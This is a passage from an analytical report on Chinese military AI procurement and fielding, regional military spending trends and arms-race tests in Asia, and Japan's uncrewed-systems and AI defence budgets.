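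The collection has large gaps, with no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the study does not show whether submarines mattered more to the PLA than deepfakes. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality and data storage. The study is hard for others to check because the original documents are no longer online and it does not identify individual tenders. Above all, a tender does not show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether a unit adopted it.

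### Who wins the contracts

Contracts are a step closer to a product. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (US Department of War, 2025), put China's total defence spending in 2024 at $304 billion to $377 billion. Per year, the AI contracts with published values come to less than 0.1 per cent of that. China's real spending on military AI must be larger, but public contracts don't reveal by how much.

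Firms that report no state ownership won 764 of the contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies won more money, $242.9 million against $100.8 million, because their average contract was over four times as large. McFaul and colleagues classified only the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, and they relied on what companies disclose about themselves. Many of the firms that report no state ownership almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the newer suppliers, won 20, including work on speech translation and a decision support system.

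The PLA's mix of suppliers affects how fast it can advance. By buying from commercial firms, it can benefit from civilian progress without having to reproduce it in a state laboratory. Universities are doing applied work too. Harbin Engineering University, for instance, won a contract for a model to replan missions for swarms of uncrewed submarines that keep their own formation. The contract shows that work on the problem is under way, but the PLA may never deploy the result.

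### What Chinese experts expect, and what worries them

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Chinese military authors expect intelligentized warfare to use AI to combine data from many sensors, shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, coordinate drone swarms and gradually take soldiers off the battlefield. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called the change a rare chance to overtake competitors.

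The same literature also contains many doubts. Bresnick looked most closely at 59 articles that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead. A group from Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considered perhaps too harsh.

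A basic problem for the PLA is that it has little combat data to train machine-learning systems on, because China has not fought a war for over four decades. Exercises supply some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat, and a program trained on them may behave differently when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still keeps some of its records on paper. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because in the confusion nobody can be sure which blip on a screen was a warship and which was a decoy.

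Testing is also difficult because no trial can cover every situation an autonomous weapon might meet. A drone that passes its own test may still fail as part of a swarm, so the PLA has to test each drone and then the whole swarm. Several authors thought the PLA lacked common standards for such tests.

A remotely piloted drone needs one link to its operator, but the members of a swarm must constantly exchange data with one another. Concerns in the writings include jamming, delays and how much video military networks can carry. Long-range data links are nearly impossible under water, so an uncrewed submarine must operate on its own or do very little.

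Other authors did not trust the software itself. They noted that neural networks produce results without explanations and that an enemy can fool them with specially designed inputs. Some feared that unreliable systems would hit civilians or friendly forces. Most of the authors Bresnick cites also thought the new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms racing, but still favoured developing them.

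These complaints are useful evidence because censorship gives Chinese authors a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, but they do not measure the PLA itself. Bresnick's search paired AI with terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", which probably turned up more authors who think about risk than a term like "logistics" would have. Bresnick also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. Some authors also had something to gain from a gloomy account. The vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance, for example, judged Chinese sensors to be well below the best foreign ones, then asked for government funding for sensor companies.

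### What has changed since 2022

Some of the tenders from 2023 and 2024 seem meant to address these complaints. The PLA asked for ways to clean up weak sensor signals, link drones and individual soldiers in self-reorganising networks, and resist jamming. It also sought large language models, which had barely come up in the earlier debate. The Department of War judged that Chinese models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024, although Probasco and colleagues still considered China behind in February 2026.

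Better language models solve only part of the data problem. They learn from ordinary text, so they can translate intercepted messages or summarise foreign news without any combat records, but they do not provide the sonar signature of a submarine that is trying to stay hidden. Supply data is easier to get because warehouses produce it every day in peacetime. RAND (2026) describes the PLA as pursuing AI for logistics, including supply and inventory management.

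The PLA still lacks combat experience. Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, believes the PLA did rather badly in its last major war, the border conflict with Vietnam nearly fifty years ago. CSIS also found that the PLA's training lacks the "smell of gunpowder".

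*Peace Disease*, the CSIS study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), draws partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA directly. It concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody planned for. Many of the tenders seek software to do this work. Either the PLA does not yet have that software in useful form, or the software does not fix the problem.

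The PLA's command structure and its corruption are reasons to suspect the second. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues expect this to slow decisions in war. A program that recommends a target in seconds saves little time if the two officers then disagree about it. Corruption may do more direct damage. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, maintenance logs and evaluation reports among its possible effects, and a program trained on false maintenance logs will wrongly predict which engines are about to fail.

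Jones and colleagues chose to study the PLA's weaknesses to balance work that focuses on Chinese strengths, and they acknowledge that the PLA has improved in almost every area. Their findings are therefore not a balanced assessment, but they weaken the case for treating AI purchases as a direct gain in fighting power.

*Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an Institute for the Study of War (ISW) study of Chinese writing on uncrewed systems, suggests that the PLA may be preparing for technologically advanced uncrewed warfare, while cheap weapons that wear the enemy down are more effective on today's battlefields. ISW acknowledges that the PLA's approach may prove better in time, and notes that China has developed uncrewed systems in response to what it saw in Ukraine and the Middle East. If the criticism is right, though, Chinese technology could advance quickly and still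 be of limited use in the war the PLA would have to fight.

### From the parade to the battlefield

China showed many of its newer weapons at a parade in September 2025, on the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. General Adams, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said the display included uncrewed underwater vessels and drones that can fly from aircraft carriers (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that some of the new weapons were already deployed and others were still in development.

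An earlier display, the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, gives a better idea of the autonomy on offer, because manufacturers at an air show describe what their products are supposed to do. Chinese firms presented truck-mounted drone launchers, pods for releasing swarms from aircraft, and a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to direct "loyal wingmen", which are uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one. The Department of War classed some of the advertised AI features, including the wingmen's AI and the advanced swarming manoeuvres, as claims about the future, and the rest as modest present abilities for narrow tasks. It found that most of the uncrewed systems that Chinese developers promoted as using AI for navigation and coordination still needed people to program fixed targets beforehand, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

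That is the most useful official judgement on Chinese autonomy, and it is a sober one from a ministry with good reason to take the PLA seriously. But the report, published in December 2025, mostly describes 2024, and the software may have changed a lot in the two years since.

Some hardware has progressed from display to use. In December 2024 observers saw a WZ-9 Divine Eagle, a large drone, operating intermittently from an airbase on the South China Sea, and the Department of War called it "semi-operational". In the same month China launched the first Type 076, an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult that will probably carry drones. In early 2025 Chinese researchers claimed to have built a drone that a submarine can launch and recover. The PLA also increasingly includes uncrewed systems in its exercises. During its 2024 drills around Taiwan, drones dropped leaflets on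 Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs, warning people there not to resist. This was a real operation, but dropping leaflets requires no AI.

The firmest evidence of Chinese AI in use comes from hacking and online influence campaigns. The Department of War reported that state-affiliated hackers had used AI to study foreign networks, trick people into giving access and refine their commands. A Chinese influence campaign known as Spamouflage spread AI-generated material online, and in August 2024 it promoted a deepfake video of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The department linked the campaign to the Ministry of Public Security, not the PLA. That difference may not matter much to a neighbouring government, but it would respond to such campaigns with better cyber defence rather than more drones.

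The table gives the furthest stage that this evidence supports for each kind of system. A system may have gone further in secret.

| System | Furthest stage with public support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed wingmen with AI | Shown | AI features still a future claim at Zhuhai in 2024 (Department of War) |
| Drone swarms | Shown | Launchers and pods on display; advanced manoeuvres still a future claim (Department of War) |
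| Carrier-capable drones and uncrewed submarines | Shown; service status unclear | Parade mixed deployed and developmental weapons (The Washington Times) |
| Submarine-launched drone | Tested, if the developers' claim is right | Chinese researchers' account (Department of War) |
| Robotic dogs for surveillance | Requested | PLA tenders (Probasco and colleagues) |
| Large surveillance drones | Partly fielded | WZ-9 flights from a South China Sea base (Department of War) |
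| Decision support | Contracted; adoption unknown | Award notices (McFaul and colleagues) |
| AI for hacking and online influence | In use, outside combat | Identified campaigns (Department of War) |

The PLA has not used anything in the table in combat, which reflects China's long peace as much as the state of its technology.

### Compared with the United States

Drone swarming requires three abilities: making large numbers of drones, launching them together, and having them coordinate while an enemy jams their signals. China is strong in the first. Jones and colleagues describe a defence industry that produces military equipment rapidly, and China Electronics Technology Group makes both drones and swarming software. The launchers at Zhuhai suggest progress on the second. There is little public proof of the third, and in 2023 and 2024 the PLA was still asking industry for ways to control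 dozens of aircraft at once and to move data within swarms. A common view is that China leads the United States in drone swarms but trails it in military AI overall. China may well lead in making and displaying swarms, but it is unknown whether either country has one that would survive a serious opponent.

The United States leads more clearly in experience. According to the newsletter item *Headlines*, American uncrewed boats have taken part in strikes on Iran, and a month earlier another picked up the crew of an Army helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Oman, the first known rescue of its kind. The boats may have been remotely controlled, but their use gives the US Navy data from real operations, which Chinese authors have long said the PLA lacks.

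The US Army was slow to adopt small drones but is now spending heavily on them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?* reports that the Army requested $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget and plans to give drones to every level of the force from the infantry squad upwards. That request alone exceeds the two-year total of published Chinese AI contracts. The figures measure different things, since many small drones contain little AI and the Chinese total omits secret work, but they show how small the visible Chinese projects are.

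The American advantage is probably widest under water. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", but note that the navy is working to improve both. The many requests for sonar software fit this assessment. Chinese AI could also change the military balance most in sonar, because better detection would threaten an advantage that American plans for defending Taiwan partly rely on.

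Decision support is harder to compare. The US armed forces have the Maven Smart System, which helps staff to identify targets. The PLA has commissioned several similar systems, but nobody outside China has published evidence of how they perform. Probasco and colleagues warn against inferring the military ranking from the commercial one, because the PLA could be quicker to put adequate models to use even though American companies make the most advanced ones.

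### How rapid, and how sure

Contract notices give a rough measure of speed. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is an increase of 20 per cent, although they report it as 16. The total value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. China's announced defence budget grew by 5.2 per cent in 2024 after inflation, so AI appears to be taking a larger share of it. The increases in number and value both exceed the 10 per cent that Wallace associated with arms races, but they are weak evidence of an arms race because they cover a single year and the PLA choosing to publish more notices could account for part of the growth.

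One can say with some confidence that the PLA is experimenting with AI broadly and quickly, because thousands of separate documents support this. Confidence about its fielding of uncrewed systems is lower and varies by system. The public record shows the least progress in weapons that select their own targets, and is least reliable there. The record omits classified programmes, which makes the PLA look weaker than it is. It also relies on parades and sales brochures, which make the PLA look stronger, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

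The Department of War credits China with the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles and describes shipyards that can build large numbers of submarines and warships. Its account of Chinese AI is much more modest. By this account, planners in Tokyo and Taipei have more to fear, for now, from the missiles than from AI. The Chinese AI most likely to worry them soon is the software that directs those missiles to their targets.

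## Military spending figures and statistical tests in Asia

Military budgets are the most direct test of the first condition, abnormal speed, although they do not show what a country's software can do. Most researchers take their figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI (2026) estimated that Asia and Oceania spent $681 billion on their armed forces in 2025. After inflation, that was 8.1 per cent more than in 2024 and the biggest yearly rise since 2009. On Wallace's scale, where 4 to 5 per cent a year is ordinary and more than 10 per cent marks an arms race, the region as a whole falls in between.

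The table gives SIPRI's inflation-adjusted figures for China and seven other countries. The yearly rates are compound rates calculated from those figures over the nine years from 2016 to 2025.

| Country | Growth in 2025 | Growth, 2016–2025 | Yearly rate, 2016–2025 | Yearly rate, 2016–2024 | Share of GDP, 2016 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.4% | 62% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 1.7%, 1.7% |
| Japan | 9.7% | 61% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.9%, 1.4% |
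| Taiwan | 14% | 59% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.8%, 2.1% |
| India | 8.9% | 39% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| South Korea | 2.6% | 30% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Australia | 3.0% | 18% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1%, 1.9% |
| Viet Nam | 27% | 49% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.5%, 2.2% |
| Indonesia | 28% | 96% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.8%, 1.0% |

In 2025 military spending grew by more than 10 per cent in Taiwan, Viet Nam and Indonesia, and by just under 10 per cent in Japan. None of the eight budgets averaged 10 per cent growth a year over the whole period, which would have meant a total increase of 136 per cent. Indonesia had the largest increase, at 96 per cent, although its dispute with China is much milder than Taiwan's or Japan's.

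A single year's growth is weak evidence of an arms race, because one large order can distort it. Mexico's military spending rose by 71 per cent in 2024 and fell by a third in 2025, yet Mexico is not generally thought to be in an arms race. Viet Nam's jump followed eight years of growth at about 2 per cent, and earlier editions of SIPRI's data had no Vietnamese figures for 2019 to 2023. Taiwan and Japan are better candidates for an arms race, because their spending was already growing at close to Wallace's ordinary rate before it sped up.

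Wallace's own measure, which multiplies the growth rates of two rivals' military spending, gives 72 for China and Japan in 2025 and 104 for China and Taiwan. Two rivals that each increased spending by 10 per cent would score 100. China and Taiwan exceed that only because Taiwan's spending grew so fast, which is the flaw Diehl pointed out. With the nine-year growth rates, both pairs score about 30.

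Total spending by the United States and China does not meet the test for an arms race. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new supplementary military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. That fall has little to do with China, but American spending in 2025 was also only 11 per cent above its 2016 level, too small a rise for an arms race.

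### Which increases concern China

SIPRI's explanations for the increases help test the second condition, that they are a response to China. It links Japan's build-up to worries about China and North Korea, and attributes Taiwan's increase to tension in the Taiwan Strait and larger, more complex PLA drills around the island. South Korea spent mostly on missile defence and the means to strike North Korea. India's budget grew partly because of its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, after which the government raised spending on military aircraft to 50 per cent above the original plan. On this account, only Taiwan's increase is mainly a response to China, though Japan's is partly one.

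American pressure also matters. After President Trump urged Taiwan to spend 10 per cent of GDP on its armed forces, its government pledged to move towards 5 per cent by 2030. Reaching 5 per cent from 2.1 per cent in five years would require military spending to grow about 19 per cent a year faster than the economy. That would put Taiwan far above Wallace's threshold for long enough to count, though passing the necessary budgets would be much harder than making the pledge.

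China's military spending looks less like a reaction to other countries. It has risen for 31 years in a row, but it averaged 1.7 per cent of GDP from 2016 to 2024 and was 1.7 per cent again in 2025. A government responding to each move by its rivals would be expected to spend a larger share of GDP in tense years. However, rounding hides some movement. If the economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2025, a 7.4 per cent increase in military spending would raise a share of 1.70 per cent only to 1.74 per cent, so a steady 1.7 per cent is compatible with a modest acceleration. The Chinese totals are also estimates, since the official budget leaves out some military items.

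The timing of Chinese and Japanese spending growth fits poorly with a simple pattern of action and reaction. China's spending grew fastest between 2002 and 2015, at 10.7 per cent a year after inflation, according to *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* (George, Hou and Sandler, 2019). Japan's grew by 0.33 per cent a year from 1991 to 2015, and began to match China's pace only after China had slowed down. Japan may still have been reacting to China, because in Richardson's model a country responds to the size of its rival's arsenal, not its growth rate. But for more than a decade the region had a one-sided build-up rather than an arms race.

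### Compared with other regions

Whether 8 per cent growth in military spending in Asia and Oceania is abnormal depends on the baseline. In 2025 spending in the world outside the United States grew slightly faster, by 9.2 per cent. European spending grew by 14 per cent and has doubled since 2016, but Europe has a large war on its territory, so slower growth in Asia and Oceania does not show that the region is calm.

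In *A Looming Arms Race in East Asia?* (The National Interest, 2014), David Kang, a political scientist who studies East Asia, compared the region's military spending with that of Latin America, which has no rising power like China. If fear of China were driving its neighbours to arm, their spending should have grown faster than Latin America's. Instead, military spending rose by an average of 148 per cent in East Asia and 269 per cent in Latin America between 1988 and 2012. The eleven major East Asian countries, including China, cut their average military share of GDP from 3.35 per cent in 1988 to 1.86 per cent in 2013, close to Latin America's 1.72 per cent. China's spending had meanwhile grown by 834 per cent. Kang concluded that China's neighbours were not matching its rapid military buildup.

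The same comparison now produces a different result. According to SIPRI, military spending in South America rose by only 5.7 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Including Central America and the Caribbean, where Mexico spent much more than before, brings the increase to roughly 15 per cent. Spending rose by about 48 per cent in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan combined, and by 43 per cent in South-East Asia. Kang averaged countries while these are regional totals, but that difference cannot explain so wide a gap. Kang's finding was sound for its time but no longer describes the region.

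*Capabilities, Costs, and Constraints* (Idomoto 2025) makes the most thorough recent case against an arms race. It first estimates how threatened each country ought to feel by adding up how much stronger each potential opponent is, giving less weight to distant opponents and leaving out pairs of democracies. The average estimate for ten East Asian countries has fallen since the Cold War and is lower than in most other regions. Most of the ten are separated from China by sea, and several are rich. Their average military spending as a share of GDP fell from about 3.3 per cent in 1990 to 1.6 per cent in 2023, when the world average was about 2.3 per cent. From 2013 to 2023, spending in most of them also grew more slowly than the world average.

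Idomoto attributes the neighbours' low military spending partly to China's methods. China presses its claims at sea mainly with coast guard ships, fishing disputes and economic pressure, and submarines do little to counter these. One objection is that the neighbours spend little because the United States protects them. Idomoto replies that this assumes the threat is large enough to call for more spending, and that several countries with modest budgets are not American allies. The reply is more convincing for Malaysia than for Japan, which is an American ally.

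Military spending as a share of GDP is a good measure of the burden on a country's economy but a poor measure of how fast its military is growing. If an economy grows by 7 per cent a year and the share stays constant, the military budget doubles in about ten years, and a rival has to face the additional ships whatever share of GDP they cost. Taiwan, for example, spent 2.17 per cent of GDP on its armed forces in 2023, according to Idomoto's table. SIPRI's figure for 2025 is 2.1 per cent, even though Taiwan's spending had just risen by more than in any year since at least 1988.

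Idomoto's spending data also stop before the increases of 2024 and 2025. SIPRI estimates that world military spending grew by 41 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Spending grew faster than that in Japan, Taiwan, Viet Nam and Indonesia, and more slowly in South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Without the slow-growing American budget, world spending grew by roughly 63 per cent. Only Indonesia exceeded that figure, though China and Japan were very close to it. The claim that East Asia arms moderately by global standards therefore still holds, but mainly because the rest of the world has been arming so fast.

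### Competition without a full-scale race

In *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014), Liff and Ikenberry disagreed with both the alarmed and the relaxed accounts. They asked why each country was arming, rather than using budgets as the main measure. Their test combined Jervis's two variables with two questions based on Glaser's work: does either side want to change the status quo, and if neither does, does each understand the other's motives? They applied it to Japan, Australia, Singapore, Viet Nam and the United States.

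They found that security dilemmas were already driving some of the competition, though the region was not in a full-scale arms race. Singapore has no territorial dispute with China and was hedging against an uncertain future, which fits a mild security dilemma. Viet Nam had raised its military budget by 70 per cent in 2011 and ordered six Russian submarines, in their view mostly to defend its claims in the South China Sea. That is a direct conflict of interest, which better information about China's intentions would not remove. Japan had elements of both. Its defence planners worried about Chinese secrecy and the pace of the PLA's modernization, and about Chinese ships near the Senkaku Islands.

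Liff and Ikenberry also argued that much of what makes rivals nervous does not show up in budgets. Joint exercises, new bases for an ally's ships and a minister's speech may all look threatening but cost very little. If this argument is right, spending data will understate a security dilemma. The data may still correctly indicate that there is no arms race, since an arms race is defined by the size and speed of the build-up.

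Andrew Tan is among the scholars Idomoto was answering. He sees rapid build-ups in China, Japan, Taiwan and the two Koreas, and thinks states have bought similar weapons to counter one another. For Tan, speed and interaction together make this an arms race. Similar purchases are weaker evidence of interaction than they seem, because countries also buy similar weapons when the same few manufacturers sell them or when they have all watched the same war. A year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chinese scholars quoted by the South China Morning Post said the invasion had led China's neighbours to step up their military preparations. They called the result an arms race around China, but a shared shock like this can raise budgets without one.

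### Do budgets respond to China's?

Economists try to separate these causes by estimating what determines each country's military spending over many years. The key result is the coefficient on a rival's spending. If Japan's coefficient for China were 0.3, a 10 per cent rise in Chinese spending would go with a 3 per cent rise in Japanese spending, after allowing for changes in Japan's income and other measured influences. A country that feels threatened should have a positive coefficient, while a negative one suggests that it feels safe or leaves the response to an ally.

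George and colleagues studied 19 countries from 1991 to 2015. Military spending by America's allies in the region, as a group, responded negatively to Chinese military spending, both over the whole period and from 2002 onward. Spending by countries outside American alliances responded negatively before 2002 and positively afterwards, when Chinese growth had picked up. George and colleagues interpreted this later response as a reaction to a threat and the main exception to a general lack of concern about China.

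They also estimated separate equations for eleven countries, with the following results for Chinese spending.

| Response to Chinese military spending, 1991–2015 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Positive and statistically significant | Japan, India, Australia |
| Not significant | South Korea, Pakistan, Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Negative and statistically significant | The Philippines, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka |

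The eleventh country was China. The results partly conflict, because Japan and Australia respond positively on their own but belong to a group of allies that responds negatively. That group also includes Pakistan, which buys Chinese weapons, and the Philippines, which was fighting insurgents at home for most of the period, so a single coefficient for it means little. The individual results are more useful and identify the three countries one would expect, though each result is based on only 25 yearly observations.

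The same study has a little evidence on whether China responds in turn. Chinese spending rose with that of the countries outside American alliances, a group that includes India, Russia and Viet Nam, but the result was only marginally significant. George and colleagues suggested territorial disputes and a Chinese drive for regional dominance as explanations, though a drive for dominance would not be a response to the neighbours.

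Economic growth had a much clearer effect. In the models that covered all 19 countries together, the coefficient on GDP was close to 1 or somewhat above it, so a country whose economy grew by 10 per cent spent about 10 per cent more on its armed forces. Two military budgets that rise together are therefore weak evidence of an arms race. If two countries each spend a fixed 2 per cent of GDP, regardless of what the other spends, and both economies grow by 6 per cent a year, both budgets will also grow by 6 per cent a year. China seems to have followed a similar pattern. Furuoka, Oishi and Karim found that past changes in China's economy helped to predict its later military spending, but not the reverse.

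Including GDP in the equation deals with that problem, but it does not account for a threat that several countries share. North Korean missile tests may raise Japanese and South Korean budgets in the same year, but North Korea publishes no usable figures, so George and colleagues had to leave it out. If Chinese spending was also rising at the time, an increase caused by North Korea could be wrongly attributed to China.

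Habit also complicates these tests, because governments usually base this year's budget on last year's. When George and colleagues added each country's own previous spending to the equation, the effect of other countries' spending was no longer significant. They thought that the addition hid real reactions. They may be right, but the statistics cannot distinguish a government that responds slowly to other countries' spending from one that follows habit.

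Other studies disagree about whether China affects military spending elsewhere in Asia. *Fear, Greed, or Garage Sale?* (1997) found that economic and bureaucratic factors predicted military spending in eight East Asian countries between 1983 and 1993, but security threats did not. *Determinants of Southeast Asian Military Spending in the Post-Cold War Era* (Wang, 2013) found that China's rise and foreign debt were significant influences in South-East Asia, though George and colleagues cite the same work as showing no reaction to a Chinese threat. Another set of estimates, for 29 countries in Asia and Oceania from 1992 to 2016, found that military spending responded to American budgets but not to Chinese ones. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have repeatedly found Richardson's pattern, but even they do not appear to be in an arms race in an analysis based on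 the hostility between them.

The worst gap is Taiwan, which George and colleagues excluded because the World Bank does not publish comparable economic data for it. Their finding that most of the region did not treat China as a threat therefore omits the place that China threatens most openly. Older work does find that Taiwan reacted. In official figures for 1953 to 2000, changes in China's military spending came before changes in Taiwan's, and the two looked like an arms race. *The Impact of US-China Relations on Taiwan's Military Spending (1966-1992)* (Yu 2002) found that Taiwan spent more in years when the United States and China were in greater conflict, and less when relations between them were volatile. Taiwan may therefore have been responding to its protector's relations with China as much as to the PLA.

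None of these statistical studies can test the 2019 warning about AI, because their data end in 2016 at the latest, a year before Xi called for an "intelligent military". At best they estimate how neighbours reacted to the PLA's missiles, ships and aircraft.

### How much of the money goes on AI

Total military budgets would be a fair guide to an AI race only if AI made up a large part of them. In 2021, Scharre used an estimate that the United States spent about $5 billion on military AI in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. The share is probably higher today because the Pentagon has since started to buy cheap drones in bulk and to use large language models.

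SIPRI cannot supply a newer figure for any country, because its definition of military spending has no category for AI. The definition covers pay and pensions, operations, procurement, research, and military aid, and AI spending may fall under nearly all of them. A data scientist's salary is personnel, a cloud subscription is operations, and the software in a missile is part of the missile's price. If a missile costs $1 million and its image-recognition program accounts for $20,000 of that, an analyst can record either sum as AI spending, a fiftyfold difference. The US Army's request for small drones raises the same problem.

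Secret programmes and off-budget spending add to the uncertainty. SIPRI notes that Iran funds parts of its drone programme outside its official military budget. Defence budgets also omit much of the cost of military AI, because private firms develop the underlying models for civilian customers. A ministry can buy access for a small fraction of what a model cost to build, so its AI budget may stay flat while its software improves greatly. A ministry can also report a large increase in AI spending without doing anything new if it relabels old data projects as AI.

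The old American share still gives a rough limit on how much AI could have contributed to recent increases. Japan spent about $5.5 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. If it had spent nothing on AI in 2024 and 0.7 per cent of its budget in 2025, AI would account for $435 million, or 8 per cent, of the increase. For Taiwan the figure would be 6 per cent. Even at three times the American share, AI would account for only about a quarter of Japan's increase. It would account for half only if Japan had added some $2.75 billion of AI spending in a single year, but SIPRI describes Japanese procurement in 2025 as mostly long-range missiles and surveillance systems.

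Japan's AI purchases are therefore very unlikely to be the main reason its budget is growing. The calculation does not rule out the second reaction Heath described in 2019, in which a country responds to Chinese AI by buying more conventional weapons. A missile Tokyo bought because it feared Chinese targeting software would look the same in SIPRI's data as one it bought because it feared Chinese ships.

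## Japan and Taiwan: what their weapons programmes respond to

Unlike SIPRI's totals, defence ministries' budget papers list each purchase and give at least the reasons officials were willing to state. If Chinese AI has set off an arms race anywhere, it should be in Japan or Taiwan. In 2019 Heath named Japan as the country most likely to match the PLA, and Taiwan is where Chinese forces are most likely to fight.

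### What Japan is buying

Japan's best-known uncrewed programme is SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a plan to defend the coast with large numbers of cheap drones, boats and small submarines. *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2025), the Japan Ministry of Defense's overview of the budget for the year from April 2026, allots SHIELD ¥100.1 billion, or about $640 million. The ministry aims to have it in place during fiscal 2027.

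The Ministry of Defense had first asked for ¥128.7 billion, and its request described the ten types of craft it wanted. Six are meant to strike ships, one to attack vehicles, one to protect radar sites against hostile drones and other threats from the air, and two to gather information. The ministry also planned a ¥2.3 billion trial of software that controls several kinds of craft at once. It did not describe any of the ten types as choosing its own targets.

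Japan's new contracts for uncrewed systems of every kind rose 150 per cent, from ¥111 billion in fiscal 2025 to ¥277 billion in fiscal 2026. This exaggerates the trend, because the defence ministry counts the whole value of an order in the year it signs the contract. Growth since fiscal 2023, when the figure was ¥179 billion, has averaged about 16 per cent a year before inflation. Some of the recent increase also makes up for earlier delays, since the government planned in December 2022 to spend ¥1 trillion on uncrewed systems over five years but signed contracts for only ¥405 billion in the first three.

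Spending on AI itself is much smaller. The ministry wants to use AI in seven fields: identifying targets, analysing intelligence, command, logistics, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and office work. The projects it listed under AI for fiscal 2026 add up to ¥17.5 billion, or 0.2 per cent of new contracts. The largest are early design work on drones to accompany Japan's next fighter, a ground vehicle that drives itself off-road, and software to help staff respond to cyberattacks. Adding the ministry's new cloud computing system, which will store the data AI needs, would bring the share to about 1.2 per cent.

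AI ranks higher in the budget request for fiscal 2027. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛力の変革に向けた予算* ("Budget for Transforming Defence Capability", 2026) puts it first among nine priorities. Malay Mail (2026) reported a record request of ¥8.9 trillion, which could reach ¥10 trillion in the final budget. The total is uncertain because the ministry left many items unpriced until the government finishes revising its security strategy.

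Two of the unpriced items come closest to what Heath called "intelligent operations". One is a decision support system for the Joint Operations Command, which Japan set up in March 2025. It would combine data from many sources, help staff select targets and show them how the battle is going. The other is a prototype "tactical AI satellite", which would process other satellites' data in orbit and exchange information directly with weapons such as long-range missiles. The ministry also wants an "AI orchestrator", a platform that chooses among several AI models according to how difficult and secret a task is.

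| Japanese programme | Money | Main purpose or reason the ministry gives |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | ¥100.1 billion in fiscal 2026 | A cheap defence against invasion |
| MQ-9B long-endurance patrol drones | ¥76.5 billion for 4 in fiscal 2026; ¥292.2 billion for 17 requested for 2027 | Watching the Pacific, where Chinese carriers are more active |
| Small attack drones | ¥36.3 billion requested for 2027, with more to be priced | Destroying troops and vehicles quickly |
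| Drones to accompany the next fighter | ¥4.8 billion in fiscal 2026; ¥9.7 billion requested for 2027 | Deception and jamming with some autonomy |
| Decision support for the joint command | Not yet priced | Faster and better decisions |
| Tactical AI satellite | Not yet priced | Faster data for long-range missiles and other weapons |

Some of this equipment is already reaching the forces. Nishanth P and Sankar report in *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities* that the Japanese company Terra Drone is supplying 300 small modular drones for training.

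The humanoid robots are further off. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *日媒：日本计划将人形机器人用于国防目的* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russia's Sputnik agency, relays a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency, which cites officials and ruling-party sources. Besides guarding bases and moving supplies, the robots might later help with reconnaissance and rescue. Japan is not considering them for direct combat, partly because they might mistake civilians for fighters. The officials expect the number of recruits to fall by about 30 per cent over the next twenty years, a problem Japan would have even if China had no AI.

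### The reasons officials give

The ministry justifies SHIELD by citing foreign countries' progress with uncrewed systems and cost. It wants large numbers of inexpensive craft to defend against "various forms of invasion including those costly manned platforms". The ten designs fit that explanation, since most are for sinking ships and only one is for stopping drones. Japan would have almost the same reasons to buy SHIELD if the PLA had the same fleet but no AI.

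The Japan Times (2025) linked the plan more directly to China, reporting it amid concern over Chinese military activity, including by ships and aircraft, near and inside Japan's waters and airspace.

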